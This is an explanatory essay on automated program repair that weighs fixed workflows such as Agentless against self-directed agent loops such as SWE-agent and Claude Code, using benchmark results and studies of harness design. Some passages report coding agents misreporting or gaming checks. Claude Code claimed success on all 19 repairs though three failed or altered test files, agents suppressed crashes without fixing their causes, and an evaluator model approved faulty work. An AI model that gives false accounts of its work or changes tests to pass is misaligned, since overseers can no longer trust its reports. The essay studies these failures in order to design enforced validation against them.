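# Fixed workflows and autonomous agent loops in long software repair tasks: what robot control architectures imply

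## Repair tasks, agent loops and what a workflow can fix in advance

Automated program repair is the branch of software engineering that builds programs to fix faults in other programs. Early systems such as GenProg tried many small edits to the faulty code and kept one that made the tests pass. Most recent systems rely on a large language model, a neural network trained on text and code to continue its input. Some of them leave every step of the repair to the model. Others follow a procedure that a person wrote beforehand and use the model only for particular pieces, such as a list of suspect files or a replacement for ten lines of code.

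Anyone who builds such a system must decide how much of the procedure to fix in advance. Robot designers faced a similar question in the 1980s and 1990s, when they had to divide control of a machine between slow planning and fast reaction. They settled largely on layered designs, which offer one possible way to divide the work in software repair too.

### One fault from report to patch

A repair task is a change to existing software that removes a reported fault or security hole without breaking anything else. For *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) wrote a minimal coding agent, Ark, and tried it on ten maintenance jobs in a miniature online shop. One job was to fix an off-by-one error in the catalogue's pagination, the code that splits the list of products into pages. Suppose the second page starts with the last product from the first. A customer notices, and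 somebody submits a short report that describes the symptom but doesn't name a source file.

The repairer has to find the code responsible, a step called localisation. This means picking one file out of about eight in the miniature shop, though it can mean one out of thousands in a large project. The next step is reproduction, in which the repairer writes a short test that requests page two and fails for as long as the fault is there. The repairer then writes the patch, a list of lines to remove and add. To validate it, the repairer runs the new test and all the old ones, in case the patch has broken something that used to work.

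The order of the steps varies, and many systems reproduce the fault before they look for it in the code, since a failing test narrows the search. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), which examined 178 entries on two public leaderboards for repair systems, uses a longer list of steps. It adds a preparatory step that indexes the code, a step that splits the task into parts, and a final step that ranks candidate patches.

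A patch can pass validation and still be wrong. In another of Valente's jobs, Ark had to make the shop reject orders that lacked a customer or products. Its patch passed every test the agent could see. A hidden test then supplied a customer record with no identification number, and the program raised the wrong kind of error.

### The agent loop and the harness

A language model takes in text and returns text, so another program has to open files and run tests for it. An agent loop is a program that repeatedly asks the model for the next action, carries it out and returns the result to the model. The model requests each action with a tool call, which is a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its input. Ark offers five tools, for listing files, reading a file, searching for text, running the tests, and submitting a patch to finish.

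Ark's whole loop is 18 lines of Python. It creates an empty memory, prompts the model for a tool call, runs the tool, adds the call and its output to the memory, and prompts the model again. It stops when the model returns a request to finish or after a preset maximum number of rounds. Ark fixed the pagination error in six tool calls and 18 seconds.

The model retains nothing between requests, so the loop must resend the task, the instructions and the relevant history every time. All of this has to fit into the context window, the most text that a model can take in at once. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The history of a long repair outgrows the window, so the loop has to leave some of it out. Ark resends only its four latest steps in full, with a short summary of which files it has read and what it has searched for.

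*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and finds seven ways of handling a context window that fills up. The simplest agent, mini-swe-agent, crashes when this happens. Several others ask a model to summarise the history, and one of these, Gemini CLI, makes another model call to check whether the summary lost anything important. With any of these methods, the agent may lose a detail from an early step that it needs much later.

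The harness is all the software around the model. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, divide it into seven parts: the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, the memory, the safety controls, the coordination of several agents, and the places where users can add functions. They point out that mini-swe-agent's whole harness takes roughly 100 lines, and that its reported scores fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the scores come from different models and dates. Even mini-swe-agent has a cost limit and a step limit, so the freest agents in use still run within limits that someone set.

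### Why length makes repair hard

A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps, so early errors can spoil later steps. Suppose a repair takes ten steps, each step goes right 95% of the time, and any error ruins the result. If errors occur independently, the chance that all ten steps go right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For fifty steps it is about 8%. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists "compounding errors" among the drawbacks of giving a model autonomy.

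Real repairs can succeed more or less often than this calculation predicts. Failures cluster in certain tasks because the clarity of the bug report affects every step, and this clustering raises the overall success rate. If steps succeed 99% of the time in half of all tasks and 91% of the time in the other half, the average is still 95%, but about 65% of ten-step repairs succeed. However, steps may become less reliable late in a run, as earlier findings drop out of the context window, which would lower the success rate.

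More importantly, the sum leaves out recovery by counting every error as final. An agent that sees a test fail can go back and look elsewhere. How easily it recovers depends on when it made the mistake. A typing error in a patch takes one more round to fix. But if the agent picked the wrong file at the start, it may write several patches and tests based on that choice before anything looks wrong.

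A check after each step lets the agent retry once if the check finds an error. If the check catches every error and the retry also succeeds 95% of the time, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The table gives the chance of a correct result with no check, with that perfect check, and with a check that catches four in five errors. It assumes that neither check rejects correct work.

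| Steps | No check | Perfect check, one retry | Check that catches 80% of errors, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 98% | 89% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% | 79% |
| 50 | 8% | 88% | 55% |

These gains are large but somewhat overstated. A model that misread the bug report once is likely to misread it again, so a second attempt is rarely as good as a fresh one. If the second attempt succeeds only half the time, the success rate of a ten-step repair rises to 78% rather than 98%, even with a perfect check. Checks also take time and use tokens, and a bad one can reject correct work.

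A further difficulty in repair is that the easiest checks come after the step that most needs one. A patch is easy to check because the tests either pass or fail, but the agent must first guess where the fault lies, and there is no such test for that guess. Agents seem to have most trouble with this step. Ceka and colleagues, whose study Rombaut summarises, followed five agents through their runs and found fault localisation to be the main bottleneck.

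### How repair systems are scored

Much of the evidence on repair agents comes from SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks drawn from real issue reports and code changes in 12 Python projects. A system receives the report and the code, and its patch is counted as correct if it passes tests that the system never sees.

OpenAI selected 500 of these tasks for SWE-bench Verified, leaving out those that looked unsolvable or too hard. According to R&D World (2026), Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had solved 95.5% and 95.0% of them by June 2026. Scores this high leave little room for one way of organising a repair to beat another.

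SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks, and many span several files. Scale Labs, the research arm of the company that built the benchmark, reported at launch that the best model solved only about 23% of them. Morph (2026), a vendor of coding tools, reports that in November 2026 the best score was 61.5% when every model ran in the same harness and 89.9% among results reported by model vendors.

The 28-point gap combines the effects of the model and the harness, the software around it, because different models top the two lists. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), who compared 66 repair systems in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, warn more broadly that two scores reported under the same benchmark name can rest on different task sets, models and numbers of attempts. Any comparison of workflows with agent loops has to account for these differences.

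### Workflows, agents and the ground between them

The usual distinction between workflows and agents comes from Anthropic. In a workflow, prewritten code determines the path and calls the model along the way, while in an agent the model directs its own process and chooses its tools. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended tasks where nobody can predict the number of steps. Its guide also describes a design that doesn't fit clearly into either category, in which one model call splits a task into parts as it goes and passes each part to another call. The guide recommends this design for code changes where nobody can predict how many files will need editing.

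Martinez and Franch use three degrees of autonomy instead of two. In emergent autonomy, the model has a goal and a set of available actions but no preset workflow, so it chooses the steps, their order and any repeats. In scaffolded execution, a person defines the stages and the allowed moves between them, and the model decides what to do within and across those stages. Fixed execution follows a strict sequence that the model does not control.

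Suppose that, when repairing the pagination error, the system first suspects the wrong file, such as the one that formats prices. Under emergent autonomy, the model can read that file, find nothing about pages and search again. A fixed sequence goes on to the patch anyway, unless its designer foresaw the mistake and included a way to return to the search. A scaffolded system can return to the search if its designer allowed that move.

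A single label for a whole system leaves out a lot, though, because some systems combine fixed steps with choices made by agents. MASAI, one of the systems in the leaderboard study, runs five stages in a fixed order but gives each stage to a small agent that works in its own way. CodeR has four ready-made plans, and a manager agent reads the bug report and picks one.

Rombaut found the same mixture in source code. The 13 agents use five basic loops: alternating reasoning with tool calls; writing, testing and revising a patch; making a plan and then executing it; starting afresh several times; and exploring a tree of alternatives. Eleven agents combine at least two of these. The model controls the process in nine agents, the surrounding code in two, and the user in one, Aider. In the remaining agent, Prometheus, the model chooses tools within a step, while code chooses the next step based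 on facts such as whether the agent reproduced the fault. Rombaut concludes that these designs lie along a spectrum rather than falling into types, and the evidence supports that.

A reader can't tell from the record of a single run whether a fixed workflow or an agent loop produced it. Ark's model chooses a tool at every round, yet six of its ten runs followed the same sequence of listing the files, reading some, submitting a patch, applying it and running the tests. A fixed workflow could have produced the same record. The two kinds of system differ in what they could have done if the first file had been the wrong one.

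### Four kinds of bound

If the choice is one of degree, it helps to ask what exactly a designer fixes. A bound is a limit on the agent, and in software repair there are four kinds:

- An order bound limits which step may follow which. AutoCodeRover searches the code first and writes the patch afterwards, and the model has no search tools once patching begins.
- A scope bound limits the files and tools within reach. In Prometheus the step that edits code has five file tools, while the step that verifies the fix can only run commands.
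- An acceptance bound sets conditions that a result must meet. Ark puts every patch through a format check and then waits for the user's approval before it applies the change.
- A budget bound limits time, tokens or retries. AutoCodeRover stops searching after 15 rounds.

A gate is a check that must pass before work moves to the next step, so it combines an acceptance bound with an order bound. An example is a rule that patching can't start until a test has reproduced the fault.

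Arguments about workflows are mostly about the order of steps, but a designer can set each kind of bound separately. Ark lets the model choose the order but restricts the files, the test command, the form of the patch and the number of rounds. A pipeline with a fixed order could still let its patching step rewrite any file in the project. Evidence that a fixed order helps or hurts is therefore little evidence about the other three kinds of bound.

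Bounds also differ in whether they are advisory or enforced. In early versions of Ark, the model sometimes patched files it had never read, so Valente added an instruction to read a file before changing it. This instruction is advisory because it works only to the extent that the model follows it. An advisory plan works the same way, but gives the model a list of steps as text. Ark's limit on file access is enforced, because the file tools check every path and keep the model inside a temporary copy of the project, whatever path it requests.

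There are three main views of how far a workflow should constrain a repair agent. The first is that code should fix the order of steps in advance and call the model only at set points, as the repair pipeline Agentless does. The second is that the model should choose its own steps, within a harness that supplies tools, feedback and a few outer limits. The third is that control should be layered, as in the three-layer architectures of robotics. The model would plan, fixed procedures would carry out routine steps, and fast, simple checks could interrupt both.

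## The case for a fixed workflow that calls the model at set steps

Programmers broadly agree on the main steps of a repair, from finding the fault to running the tests. Supporters of fixed workflows think ordinary code should set this sequence, because people already know it. They would use the model only for what ordinary code does badly, such as working out which file a vague complaint is about.

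Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued for a fixed workflow in *Agentless* and built a repair system of the same name to test the idea. They thought agents at the time misused their tools and chose actions with few checks on whether those actions made sense. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, which made it hard to find where it had gone wrong. Agents were also poor at discarding misleading information, so one mistake could spoil every later decision.

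The security company Trail of Bits took a similar view when it built Buttercup for the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. *SoK*, a study of the contest (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports that the company's engineers split each job into well-defined subtasks and used models only where traditional tools fell short. They avoided expensive reasoning models because they believed mid-tier ones could handle such small subtasks.

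### Agentless, stage by stage

Agentless first narrows down where the fault is. The model receives only the issue report and an indented list of the project's files and folders, and names the files most likely to need a change. A separate search looks for code similar in meaning to the report. The program combines the two lists and keeps three files. The model then receives only the headers of the classes and functions in those files, and picks which to examine. Finally, it receives the full code of those classes and functions and names the places to edit. Agentless runs this last step four times, producing four sets of locations.

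The table shows how much code remained after each step, and how often it still contained the place that the project's developers had edited.

| Step | Average lines of code left | Tasks where the right place remained |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 3,424 | 82% |
| Classes and functions | 698 | 58% |
| Edit locations, each of four sets | 165 to 213 | 48% to 50% |
| Edit locations, four sets pooled | 342 | 56% |

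In the repair stage, the model receives each set of locations with ten lines of code on either side and writes ten patches for it, for a total of 40. Each patch consists of a snippet to find and its replacement, which is shorter and less error-prone than rewriting a whole file.

The program then has to choose one of the 40 candidate fixes. Because the issue is new, the project has no test that detects it, so the model writes 40 candidate tests. The program runs them on the unrepaired code, discards any that don't show the fault, and keeps the most common of the rest. It also runs the project's existing tests. The model identifies any passing tests that a correct fix might have to break, and the program sets them aside. The other passing tests serve as regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works.

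Agentless selects the patches with the fewest regression failures, then keeps only those that pass the new reproduction test. If none passes, it ignores that test. It then strips out differences in spacing and comments among the remaining patches and submits the patch that occurs most often.

Xia and colleagues measured what each filter added on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The vote alone gave 77 correct fixes. Adding regression tests raised this to 81, and adding reproduction tests raised it to 96. The last gain is surprising, because only 94 of the 213 reproduction tests accepted the developers' own fix. The fallback probably limited the harm from faulty tests, since a test that rejects every patch has no effect. Still, a perfect choice among the 40 patches would have solved 126 tasks.

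Agentless solved 96 of 300 tasks, or 32%, the best result of any open-source system in a 2024 comparison, although closed products reached 43%. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o and cost $0.70 per task. SWE-agent, an agent loop, solved 55 tasks with the same model at $2.53 per task. On SWE-bench Verified, Agentless solved 38.8%.

Agent loops have since scored far higher. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard last updated in September, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-swe-agent, where the model's only tool is a command line. Part of the rise may come from memorization. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. The models are also much stronger than GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the two scores whether a loop beats a workflow. But the 2024 premise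 that models get lost when they choose their own steps no longer holds for tasks of this size.

### The fixed pipeline for patching vulnerabilities

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, seven systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching vulnerabilities in real C and Java projects without human help. Zhang and colleagues found that all seven used the same outer sequence for patches. Each system generated a patch, sometimes after a separate analysis of the cause, and validated it, repeating these steps if necessary. It then removed duplicates and submitted its patches. The systems differed widely in how much freedom they gave the model within that sequence.

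Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, describe FuzzingBrain, which came fourth and whose basic patcher follows a fixed pipeline. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, set out the general form of this design. Three of the four authors had worked on FuzzingBrain. The pipeline has six steps:

1. **Crash trace.** The pipeline starts with an input that crashes the program. The crash report contains a stack trace, which lists the function that crashed, the function that called it, and so on back to the start.
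2. **Static analysis.** A program takes function names from the trace and looks up their source code without running it. In FuzzingBrain's basic version, a model helps to pick the functions.
3. **Prompt.** A template combines the trace, the functions and the code change that introduced the vulnerability. Fixed rules shorten the prompt if it is too long.
4. **Patch.** The model returns complete new versions of the functions in a set format, and the program discards any other answer. Ordinary code then makes the replacement.
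5. **Validation.** The program compiles the result, tries the crashing input again and runs the project's tests, all in an isolated copy.
6. **Restart with feedback.** If anything fails, the program adds the failed patch and the error messages to the prompt and tries again, up to a limit. FuzzingBrain then passes the task to the next model on its list.

The program determines each next step, including whether to run the tests and when the job is finished. In the basic design, the model can open only the files that the program supplies.

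The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the model still makes decisions within its own step. Agentless, for example, lets the model choose which existing tests to exclude. If it excludes the one test that would have caught its mistake, the workflow accepts the bad patch even though every later step runs as designed.

### Predictable cost and reproducibility

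A fixed workflow makes a roughly known number of model calls, so its owner can estimate the bill in advance. An agent loop with a cap of one million tokens also has a known maximum cost, but it may hit the cap halfway through and return nothing. A workflow avoids this by setting aside part of the budget for each stage. A harness could get most of this benefit by reserving some of a loop's budget for the final tests.

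Workflows also tend to use few tokens, but this has more to do with the narrow scope of their prompts than with their fixed steps. Xu and colleagues found that their fixed workflow generally used the fewest tokens, which they attribute to prompts confined to the crash trace and the recent code change. Running time was less predictable. With GPT-5, the workflow took 81 minutes to patch one vulnerability in Apache Commons Compress, a file compression library, while the coding agent Claude Code took ten.

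Falling prices have made the saving less important. Claude Opus 5 used about 1.09 million tokens per task in Vals AI's tests, roughly 14 times what Agentless used on a somewhat different set of tasks. But the same loop cost $0.10 per task with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which solved 96.4% of them. A workflow using that model might well cost less, but it would save only a few cents per task on tasks like these.

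The cost argument is stronger for problems that recur. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026), a paper on failures in live computer systems, proposes that an agent should explore each new problem and that its repeated successes should then become fixed workflows that need no model at all. This proposal does require a fixed order of steps. The savings in software repair would depend on how often the same fault returns in the same form, and most bug reports describe something new.

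Reproducibility is another common argument, and *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives it as the reason systems like Agentless use a structured pipeline. A workflow reproduces the sequence of steps, but the patch can still vary, because Agentless generates 36 of its 40 patches with deliberate randomness. This benefit does come from fixing the order of steps, and it's useful for experiments, since a team can change the model or one prompt and keep the rest of the process the same. A team that only wants to know what happened in a particular run can save the model's outputs, which works equally well for a loop.

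### Debugging and a smaller space of actions

The Agentless table is a good argument for fixed stages because it shows a designer which step to improve. After files are chosen, the largest loss comes when the model narrows them to functions. Such a table is hard to compile for a free-running loop, where one run may search for the fault three times and another may never search explicitly. Xu and colleagues also call the fixed pipeline transparent and easy to debug, and note that its parts are easy to add or remove.

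The benefit here comes from constraining the order of steps, but a light constraint may be enough. A harness could require the model to write down the suspected file and function before it edits anything, then leave it free to search again. This would give the designer something to measure in every run without fixing the whole sequence of steps.

The argument for a smaller space of actions is that it gives the model fewer ways to go wrong. At each step, Agentless shows the model a limited amount of text and accepts one kind of answer. Xia and colleagues have some evidence that limiting the text helped GPT-4o. When the model chose functions from headers alone, its selection still included the right place in 58% of tasks, at a cost of $0.02, compared with 54% and $0.15 when it saw the complete files.

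This argument has weakened the most as models have improved. A command line lets a model take an enormous range of actions, and current models handle that well on SWE-bench Verified. Even GLM 5.3 Flash, which costs $0.02 per task, scores 92% there. Safety is still a reason to restrict tools, since a model that can't run commands can't use them to delete files. But permissions can impose the same limit on an autonomous loop, so it doesn't require a fixed order of steps.

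### Validation that cannot be skipped

An agent that decides when it has finished can be wrong. Xu and colleagues asked Claude Code to repair 19 vulnerabilities, and it reported success on all of them. When the researchers ran the full tests, they found three cases in which the patched program failed or the agent had changed the test files. In a fixed pipeline, code runs the tests and checks the results, so acceptance of a patch doesn't depend on the model's own assessment.

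This is the strongest of the five arguments, and it requires the least fixed workflow. The acceptance bound is what matters here, and its only rule about order is that validation comes before submission. An agent loop can follow that rule if its submit tool runs the tests, and a scope bound can keep the agent away from the test files. RoboDuck, a contest finalist designed to give models as much autonomy as possible, also compiled each patch and reran the crashing input before accepting it.

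Forced validation also catches only the faults its checks can detect. Zhang and colleagues ran two reference agents on the contest's vulnerabilities and had experts examine the patches that passed every automatic check. The experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's patches and 46% of a simpler agent's. The more accurate finalists had error rates of 16% to 21% and tended to use extra checks, such as testing the patched program with several crashing inputs or a burst of random inputs.

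A badly designed gate can make results worse. *Repeton* (Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) describes a staged repair system that judges patches by trying to reproduce the fault. It solved 11.67% of SWE-bench Lite. When reproduction fails, the system can reject several valid patches and then accept the last one by default, though earlier ones are often better. Agentless handles this better by falling back on its other tests.

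### When the crash trace leaves out the cause

The main objection to the patching pipeline is that it looks for the cause of a crash near the crash. Suppose a function sets the wrong size for a shared buffer when the program starts. Minutes later, another function writes past the end of the buffer and the program crashes. The first function has already returned, so it isn't in the stack trace. The pipeline shows the model only the second function, and the model adds a length check there. The crash stops and the tests pass, but the buffer is still the wrong size.

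Xu and colleagues acknowledge this as a key limitation of the design. Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness in the contest, where most finalists failed to patch infinite loops and crashes of the Java runtime itself, which leave little useful trace. A model that directs its own search could look for every place that sets the buffer size. But it might not, since the two reference agents also sometimes suppressed a crash without fixing its cause.

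Defenders of the pipeline can reply that a designer who knows about this weakness can widen the search. FuzzingBrain runs 13 patching strategies in parallel. One prompts the model to name suspect functions that don't appear in the crash log and, if a patch fails, adds data on which code ran. Another lets the model request the source of any other function. If half the allotted time passes without a crashing input, a further strategy has the model score every function that test inputs can reach, then tries to patch the five most likely to contain the bug. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, ran eight different patchers, some fixed pipelines and others agents.

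Of these measures, plain retries help least, because the model sees the same functions again and the cause is still missing from them. The others work better but need a lot of computing power. Sheng and colleagues used about 100 virtual machines in the final. Only 23% of FuzzingBrain's submitted patches were correct, and Zhang and colleagues think this was probably because its parallel strategies produced bursts of bad patches without enough filtering. Time limits are also a problem. Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability, and in one case building the network analyser Wireshark used up most of that, although one of the team's patchers could fix the fault when run alone.

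Widening the search also gives the model back some control, since a model that can request any function chooses its own scope. This can be worthwhile. *VulnResolver* (2026) starts from an Agentless-style workflow that resolves 48.8% of vulnerability reports at about 3 cents each. It adds two agents inside the workflow, one to collect context and one to work out which safety properties the code should satisfy. The success rate rises to 75.0% and the cost to about 7 cents, still below the 11 cents for SWE-agent. The main steps keep their fixed order, so at least part of the gain probably comes from letting an agent decide what to read.

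## The case for letting the model direct its own loop

VulnResolver lets a model choose what to read but keeps the main steps in a fixed order. Supporters of self-directed agents would let the model choose the steps as well, because different faults need different steps. A misspelt setting may need one search and one edit, while a crash that occurs only under heavy load may need many experiments to identify a suspect file. The most useful next step depends on what the last one revealed, which the designer of a fixed workflow can't know in advance.

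A capable model can often infer the next step, so a designer doesn't need to add a branch for every situation they foresee. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues more broadly that every harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do alone. These assumptions go out of date as models improve, so it recommends that developers keep asking what the harness can stop doing.

Supporters of letting the model direct its own loop still want some limits. An Anthropic engineer who built a harness for long coding jobs preferred to specify what the agents had to deliver and let them work out how. This approach relies more on rules about which results to accept than on rules about the order of steps.

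### From special commands to a plain shell

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built SWE-agent, an early self-directed repair agent that used GPT-4 Turbo. At each turn the model wrote a short thought and one command, and the harness returned the command's output. The researchers first gave the model a plain Linux shell, but it struggled, partly because the shell's editing commands are clumsy for multi-line changes and don't show the result.

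They therefore added commands designed for a model. One replaces a range of lines and displays the new version. Another opens a file 100 lines at a time. A search that finds more than 50 matches returns a request for a narrower query instead of the matches. If an edit introduces a syntax error, a checking program called a linter rejects it and the model has to try again. The harness keeps the last five outputs in full and shortens each earlier one to a single line.

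The table shows how the agent performed on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite when the researchers changed one part of this interface or removed the interface entirely.

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No linter | 15.0% |
| All earlier output kept in full | 15.0% |
| Whole files shown at once | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Plain shell only | 11.0% |
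| No editing command | 10.3% |

A three-point gap is only nine tasks, so chance may explain part of the smaller differences, but the interface as a whole clearly helped this model.

These commands don't fix the order of steps, but the successful runs followed a similar course. In all of them, the model began by writing a script to reproduce the fault or by searching for the code responsible. From the fifth turn on, it mostly alternated between editing and running code, and it often went back to searching when the output revealed something new. A fixed workflow would have needed a branch for each return to searching.

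Members of the same team later released a much simpler successor, *mini-swe-agent*, which drops all the special commands. The model replies with a shell command, and the loop runs it as a separate process and appends the output to the history. File changes persist between commands, but directory changes don't. The developers explain that models have improved so much that a useful agent no longer needs most of the earlier interface, and they recommend the simple version as the default. SWE-bench also uses it for a leaderboard that keeps the loop the same and varies only the model. Current models score highly on SWE-bench Verified with the plain shell that held back GPT-4 Turbo.

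### How Claude Code runs a repair

Claude Code has more machinery than mini-swe-agent, but leaves nearly all the decisions to the model. Xu and colleagues describe a loop that starts each step by summarising earlier exchanges and tool output. The model then requests a tool. A scheduler checks the request against permission rules, such as limits on writing files or using the network, and runs dependent actions in sequence, so an edit finishes before a test begins. OpenAI's Codex also runs on a loop of model and tool calls, with its own methods for managing context, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

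Claude Code can also keep a to-do list, which the model writes and edits with a tool. The list is advisory, so the model can skip an item or replace the whole list. In the 19 vulnerability repairs that Xu and colleagues logged, the model used the list in 13 and not in the other six, whereas a fixed workflow would have used the same plan for all 19.

### One failed patch in each design

In the pagination fault, page two starts with the last product from page one. Suppose a catalogue function returns products from a given position, and the web page passes it the position of the last product shown instead of the next one. A pipeline and a self-directed agent both start with the wrong repair, shifting the position by one inside the function. The new test passes, but an old test fails because the spreadsheet export was using the function correctly and now skips a product.

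The pipeline adds the failed patch and the error message to the model's prompt and restarts the sequence. If its rules again select only the catalogue file, the error message shows that the export broke, but the model can't open the export or the web page. The model may then add a special case for the export that passes the tests but leaves the real mistake in place.

The agent receives the failed test as another observation in the same run, so it can search for every call to the function and compare them. It finds that the export passes the next position while the web page passes the last one, so it undoes its first patch, corrects the web page and runs the tests again.

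Agents don't always use this freedom well. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared runs from three agents. One task was to fix Pylint, a program that checks Python code, which was checking files the user had told it to ignore. SWE-agent reproduced the fault and reasoned about it correctly, but its first patch made Pylint ignore every file. It spent the rest of the run debugging that patch and writing tests, and never gave the relevant function access to the user's settings. Another agent, OpenHands, made that change and solved the task.

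The agents in the study edited the right files in 72% to 81% of their failed runs. This suggests many of those runs needed a better idea for the patch more than another search for the file. A self-directed loop lets the model drop a bad idea, but the model still has to recognise that the idea is bad.

### Scripts in place of ready-made tools

Anyone who chooses the model's tools in advance has to guess what it will need to find out. Xu and colleagues gave their own single-agent system tools for reading source code, finding references and testing patches. Claude Code could also write a script and run it through the shell. In the pagination example, a short script could list every call to the catalogue function and the position each call passes.

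Scripts also save space in the context window, because only what they print enters it. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Opus 4.6 filter its tools' output this way raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 45.3% to 61.6%. The benefit for repair could be smaller, since source files usually contain less clutter than web pages.

But the harness receives a shell command as a single string, which is hard to check. A dedicated tool has named inputs, so the harness can inspect them before the tool runs. An editing tool, for example, can refuse to overwrite a file that has changed since the model last read it. Anthropic recommends dedicated tools for actions that need a security boundary, and suggests asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. These checks restore an enforced bound on scope, though the model still chooses the order of steps.

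### Removing steps as models improve

The most detailed account of removing workflow steps comes from Anthropic, where an engineer built a harness that turns a short prompt into a whole application. The version for Claude Opus 4.5 had three agents. A planner wrote a specification, a builder worked through it one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator tested each sprint against agreed criteria. If the work failed any criterion, the builder had to revise it.

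When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The builder then worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program. The engineer was now removing one part at a time, because an earlier attempt to strip the harness back all at once had given worse results. Without the planner, the builder started coding straight away and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator was still useful too, and found a record button that didn't capture any sound.

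This is one developer's experience with a few new applications, and repairing an old program is a different job. Still, it suggests that improvements in models affect some steps more than others, since the fixed sequence in the middle became unnecessary while the plan at the start and the check at the end still helped.

*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic also removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Cat Wu gave an example in the interview *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). Under the old prompt, the model always had to verify changes to a program's visible interface, which is excessive when a user only wants to reword a label. Older models still receive the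 full prompt.

Extra instructions can also do harm. In April 2026 Anthropic added one to make Claude's answers shorter, then withdrew it four days later because, combined with other prompt changes, it had made the code worse. But all these instructions were advisory, so we can learn little from their removal about whether to remove a step that code enforces, such as running the tests before submission.

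Supporters also argue that a self-directed agent improves with each new model and needs little work on the harness. Anthropic gave three models the same system for summarising their own history during BrowseComp. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43%, Opus 4.5 68% and Opus 4.6 84%. A better model also improves the answer at each step of a fixed workflow, but the workflow can't use the model's better judgement about which step to take.

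The claim about maintenance is less convincing. *All insights*, a set of notes on podcasts, quotes Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, as saying that developers can engineer around a model to extend its abilities by perhaps 10% to 20%, or "just wait for the next model". Cherny also says that no part of the current Claude Code existed six months earlier. A team that rewrites its harness that often is doing a lot of maintenance. mini-swe-agent is better evidence for the claim because it has so little code to maintain.

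Some developers recommend the opposite. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) advises changing the harness after every mistake so that the agent can't repeat it. An experiment that Barbaste and colleagues summarise gives this approach some support. Researchers started with a shell-only agent and had software improve the harness automatically, until the agent solved 71.9% of SWE-bench Verified. The gains came from better tools, long-term memory and the code between the model and its tools, while changes to the system prompt alone didn't help. A developer could reasonably both delete old instructions and add new tools.

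### Long sessions, repeated actions and early stopping

In a long session, an agent can lose instructions the user gave at the start. For example, a user might ask an agent to fix the pagination error and leave the payment code alone. Forty steps later, the harness summarises the history and mentions only the pagination error, so the restriction is no longer in the model's context. A better summary may preserve the restriction while still letting the model take any step next. But only an enforced limit, such as a permission rule that blocks changes to the payment folder, makes the restriction independent of the summary.

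Some models also behave differently as the context window fills. Anthropic's engineer found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to finish its work prematurely when it seemed to be near the limit, and that summaries didn't solve this. The harness instead stopped the session and started a fresh one with a written handoff of the current state and next steps. This brings back a small bound on the order of steps, since the agent has to stop and write the handoff whether or not that suits the task. Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, so the engineer removed the resets.

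Repetition is another common failure. Yang and colleagues found that SWE-agent often edited the same few lines repeatedly after introducing a syntax error. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure. The linter reduces the damage by discarding bad edits. Valente instead gives Ark's model an advisory rule not to repeat a search unless it still needs information.

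A budget cap is the simplest remedy for a stuck agent. SWE-agent's successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while its unsuccessful ones averaged 21, and 93% of the successes came before the agent had used up its $4 budget. A cap would therefore have cut off few successful runs. After stopping a run, the harness can start again with an empty history, so the failed attempts no longer influence the model. A pipeline does much the same after a failed patch, but here the agent first gets a chance to recover on its own.

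Agents also stop too soon. One vulnerability in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, came from a loop that counted the colons in a server's address. The loop restarted its search from the beginning each time, so it kept finding the first colon and never ended. Xu and colleagues report that Claude Code produced an incorrect patch: it made one change, judged it sufficient and finished before trying every input known to trigger the fault.

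Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes a Claude Code command that lets the user state a condition for finishing. Whenever the agent tries to stop, a separate model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if it isn't met, up to a maximum number of turns that the user sets. The command restores an acceptance bound and a budget bound but leaves the order of steps to the agent.

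The check is only as good as the evaluator, though. In early runs of Anthropic's application harness, the evaluator found real faults, rated them unimportant and approved the work anyway. Its grading became reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its prompt. Conditions that code can test are more reliable. If the harness had prevented Claude Code from finishing until the program handled every known triggering input, it would probably have caught the ZooKeeper mistake.

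## The case for layers: three-layer robot architectures

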